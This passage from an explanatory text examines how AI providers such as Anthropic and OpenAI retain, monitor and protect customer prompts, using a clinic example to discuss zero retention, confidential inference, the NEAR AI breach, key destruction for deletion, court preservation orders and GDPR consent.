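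Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the businesses it consulted mostly accepted the security argument, but the rule caused difficulties for many in regulated industries. Adding Anthropic as a holder of sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. They also wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, already cleared to read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. The head of a group of large banks described part of the problem as "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

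Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and most were large companies. A bank with a security team to investigate alerts at night may welcome them more than a clinic with one practice manager would.

In August, OpenAI sided with the customers and said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero retention. It also previewed a system that looks for patterns without showing the text to OpenAI staff.

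*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that a provider's software may still be able to read text that its employees can't. It argues that sensitive work needs a service whose provider can't access the data at all, and that "unsafe" is too vague a trigger for reading prompts. It says many large cloud companies look at customers' data only when a warrant or similar legal process requires it, and recommends that rule instead. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

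The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The EU AI Act, however, sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, though for most of them it doesn't expressly require the full text of requests. A deployer could therefore keep the log entries for six months and the text for a week, if a week was enough to investigate misuse.

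### What the provider can still see

Anthropic responded to the objections with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that the 30-day requirement remains, but customers can keep the text in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud service periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the text. If the software finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related text.

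Accounts differ on what the customer's staff can read. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that they review the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the safety records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly. Both could be right if customers keep their own copies of conversations and use the transcript numbers in a Safety Case to find them. In that case, a customer without copies might receive an alert it couldn't investigate.

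The table compares the main arrangements as of late November 2026. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's developer documentation, and the Anthropic entries come partly from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| Arrangement | Where the text stays after the reply | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable 5 | With Anthropic or the cloud reseller for at least 30 days | Text, through a restricted process, for example after software flags it |
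| Anthropic's temporary zero retention, for eligible customers | Nowhere, unless the law or an investigation of misuse requires it | Results from safety classifiers |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | Alerts and monitoring metadata |
| OpenAI's default for its API | With OpenAI for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases | Logs that may include text |
| OpenAI's zero retention | Nowhere, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Those images, safety signals, and account and usage data |
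| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted, on servers that OpenAI manages | No text, unless the law requires a person to review it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | Flagged text |

Under every arrangement in the table, software on the provider's or a reseller's computers has to process the text to answer the request. Zero retention is a promise not to store the text afterwards. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and a result such as "biological weapons" beside a company's name could damage the company even without the text of the conversation.

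The providers can also withdraw the promise. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice. Anthropic may change or end its temporary arrangement. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or hosted agent sessions. The clinic should check which features its contractor's agent uses before telling patients that the provider keeps nothing.

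### Metadata, signals and summaries

A provider could keep only metadata, which may be enough to notice a stolen key but not to judge what a request was for. Metadata can also reveal more than people expect. If every request on Thursday afternoons comes from the clinic's addiction service, anyone who also has the appointment list can infer which patients are probably being treated for addiction.

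Each alert in Private Safety Processing reveals only a small amount of information about the text. If there were 20 alert categories and five levels of severity, each alert would be one of 100 possibilities, which is less than seven bits of information. A one-page letter contains thousands of bits, so an alert can't reproduce it. But whoever writes the categories decides what customers are flagged for, and a category could be much more intrusive than "cyberattack". Customers therefore need to know the categories as well as where their data is stored.

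Summaries can describe what thousands of people do without identifying any of them. Anthropic's Clio system has a model describe each conversation without private details, groups similar conversations and reports only the groups. Anthropic says Clio requires a minimum group size, automatically checks its results for private information and gives employees no access to raw conversations.

A minimum group size doesn't always protect privacy. Suppose one report covers 11 members of staff, four of whom asked about debt, and the next covers ten, three of whom did. Anyone who knows who left between the two reports can work out that this person had asked about debt. A designer can avoid this by not publishing overlapping groups or by adding small random errors to the counts. Even then, the provider can't use a summary that hides every individual to identify which account to suspend, so such summaries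 are useful for measuring how common a kind of misuse is but are little help in stopping it.

### Watching the people who read

When someone needs to read the text, the system can at least record the access. Anthropic says only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own audit logs of who looked at their data. These seem more valuable than a log that only the provider can inspect.

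A stronger rule would require two people to approve each reading. Anthropic requires two-party approval for access to its model weights, but its retention page doesn't mention a second approval for reading conversations. At the clinic, the rule could work by splitting the key K that decrypts a letter into two pieces:

A = a random string as long as K

B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K, but A ⊕ B equals K. If the practice manager holds A and a doctor holds B, neither can open the letter without the other.

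Requiring a second person's approval makes secret browsing much harder, unless the two people collude. It also slows an urgent investigation when one of them is asleep. A second approver who gets 50 requests a day may start to approve them without reading, as many people do with permission prompts. The requirement works best when people rarely need to read the text, which is another reason to let software do the first check.

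### Inference inside protected hardware

A provider could prevent its own staff from seeing the text even while the model processes it. *Confidential inference* uses the same trusted execution environments that could protect downloaded weights, here to protect the customer's request from the provider. The customer's program checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the letter so that only the approved software can open it. The model writes the summary inside the protected environment, which encrypts it before sending it back.

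Metz reports that OpenAI was testing private inference with a few customers in November 2026. The company NEAR AI was already selling private inference for open models, and an attack that month showed the limits of its protection.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder ran code on one of its servers by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models there. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests while that server was processing them, including requests in confidential mode. The report does not establish whether the intruder read any.

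This did not require a hardware failure, because SGLang ran inside the protected environment and needed to read the requests. Attestation wouldn't have warned customers, because it identifies the software but doesn't prove that the software has no flaws. A customer who checked the hash would have found that it matched the program NEAR AI had promised to run.

The intruder did more harm outside the protected environment. NEAR AI confirmed that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that didn't use the protected hardware. Logs exposed two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI revoked. To avoid this, the clinic's gateway could record a key's number or hash instead of the key itself. Either would identify the key without letting a reader use it.

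NEAR AI published its account the day after the attack and had a strong interest in protecting its reputation, but it was fairly direct about the most embarrassing part. Its experience is a reason to keep the software inside the environment small and to log little. The method is still worth using, because without it the company's own administrators could have read the requests too.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining difficulties. Each update changes the hash, so after an attack like the one on NEAR AI, a customer who accepted only the old hash would refuse the repaired server and keep trusting the vulnerable one. Appeals are hard because the provider can't check a complaint about a false alarm unless the customer shows it the text.

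### Deleting text from a log that nobody may change

Suppose that a patient asks the clinic to delete everything about her. Her letter went to the model on day 12, and the log's hashes would reveal any attempt to alter that day's entry. The clinic can satisfy both demands if it never puts the letter in the log. For each request, the gateway:

1. generates a random key K and a long random value r;
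2. computes a fingerprint of the letter m, F = H(r ‖ m), and writes F in the log;
3. encrypts r and m together with K and stores the result C somewhere else;
4. keeps K in a separate key store.

While the key K exists, an authorised person can decrypt the encrypted letter C, recompute the fingerprint and check it against the stored fingerprint F. To delete the letter, the clinic destroys K. Nobody can then recover the letter from F or C, but the log still passes all its integrity checks because F hasn't changed. The clinic should also delete C. Destroying K matters mainly for copies of C that the clinic can't easily reach, such as those in old backups.

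The random value has to be deleted along with the letter, because anyone who had it could test guesses about the letter's contents against F. If a referral template allowed 2,000 patients and 500 diagnoses, a computer could hash all 1,000,000 combinations in seconds.

The clinic also needs a separate key for each request. With a single key for the whole log, it couldn't delete one person's letters without deleting everyone's. Separate keys take little storage, since even 200 requests a second would produce only about 550 megabytes of 32-byte keys a day. The gateway must not calculate them all from one master key, because it could then recreate any key it had destroyed. Backups of a key must be deleted too, so if the clinic keeps backups for 30 days, deletion takes up to 30 days.

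The rest of the entry stays, including the contractor's account, the time and the fact that the agent read letter 3,381. If the document store's index links that number to the patient, anyone with both the log and the index can tell that her letter went to a model, even though they can't read it. The clinic could use a random reference in the log and keep the link in a table that it can delete. Even then, if the clinic received only one referral that morning, a request logged at 10:42 would point to her. The GDPR covers information about anyone who can reasonably be identified, so the clinic can't assume that a log of fingerprints falls outside it.

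The GDPR also makes exceptions to the patient's right to deletion where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim.

### When a court forbids deletion

In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI therefore had to keep chats that users deleted that June and expected to be gone within a month, although neither the company nor the users had chosen to keep them.

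OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep what it had already saved, along with data from certain accounts the newspaper had flagged. The court separately ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Someone who describes their job, town and illness may still be recognisable after their name is removed.

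OpenAI said that the preservation order didn't affect its zero-retention customers because it never had their data. This is an advantage of zero retention over a promise to delete later. Protection is less certain when a customer stores the text for the provider's safety checks, as under EFS. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, neither company had addressed whether someone suing the provider could demand those logs. A court might decide that the provider didn't control them, but the person suing could then ask the customer for them directly.

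The clinic could face such a demand itself. Once it expects a lawsuit, destroying a relevant key could count as destroying evidence, so its key store needs a way to suspend deletion for particular requests. Separate keys also let the clinic preserve the contractor's requests while deleting everybody else's. Jakubowski (2026), in *AI Security And Access Controls*, advises organisations to include AI tools in their plans for preserving evidence. A user's log entries can also become evidence against the user. Jakubowski describes a New York ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a defendant's conversations with a public AI tool when his lawyer hadn't directed them.

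### Consent to being logged

Logs often contain data about people who did not agree to the logging themselves. Anthropic's 30-day rule applied to organisations, whose managers could accept it or do without Fable 5. Their employees had no separate choice, and their patients or clients had none. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the business customer is the *controller* of personal data in its requests, meaning the party that decides why and how to use it. Anthropic processes the data on the customer's behalf. A clinic that uses the model therefore owes its patients an explanation of the logging.

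The contractor probably doesn't consent in any strong sense either. If the clinic makes logging a condition of the work, the contractor can refuse only by giving up the job. Consent that someone can't refuse without losing out is suspect under the GDPR, which allows other legal grounds for keeping data, such as a legal duty or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

For a log meant to detect misuse, those other grounds make more sense than consent. Suppose the clinic relied on the contractor's consent, and the contractor had been selling patients' details. On day 40, the contractor could withdraw consent and ask the clinic to erase the evidence. The clinic would do better to tell the contractor before day 1 what it records, who can read it and when it deletes the text, without presenting the logging as a choice.

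Consent suits uses of the conversations that the log doesn't depend on, such as training a model. If consent is withdrawn, the clinic can stop the use and destroy the relevant keys. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful under the GDPR, and it can't take back anything a reviewer has already read.

A patient who objects to the arrangement can ask the clinic to stop sending her letters to the model. The clinic can agree, destroy the keys to her earlier letters and remove the link between her name and the log. The entry for 10:42 on day 12 will still show that the contractor's agent summarised somebody's letter, and the clinic should tell her so.
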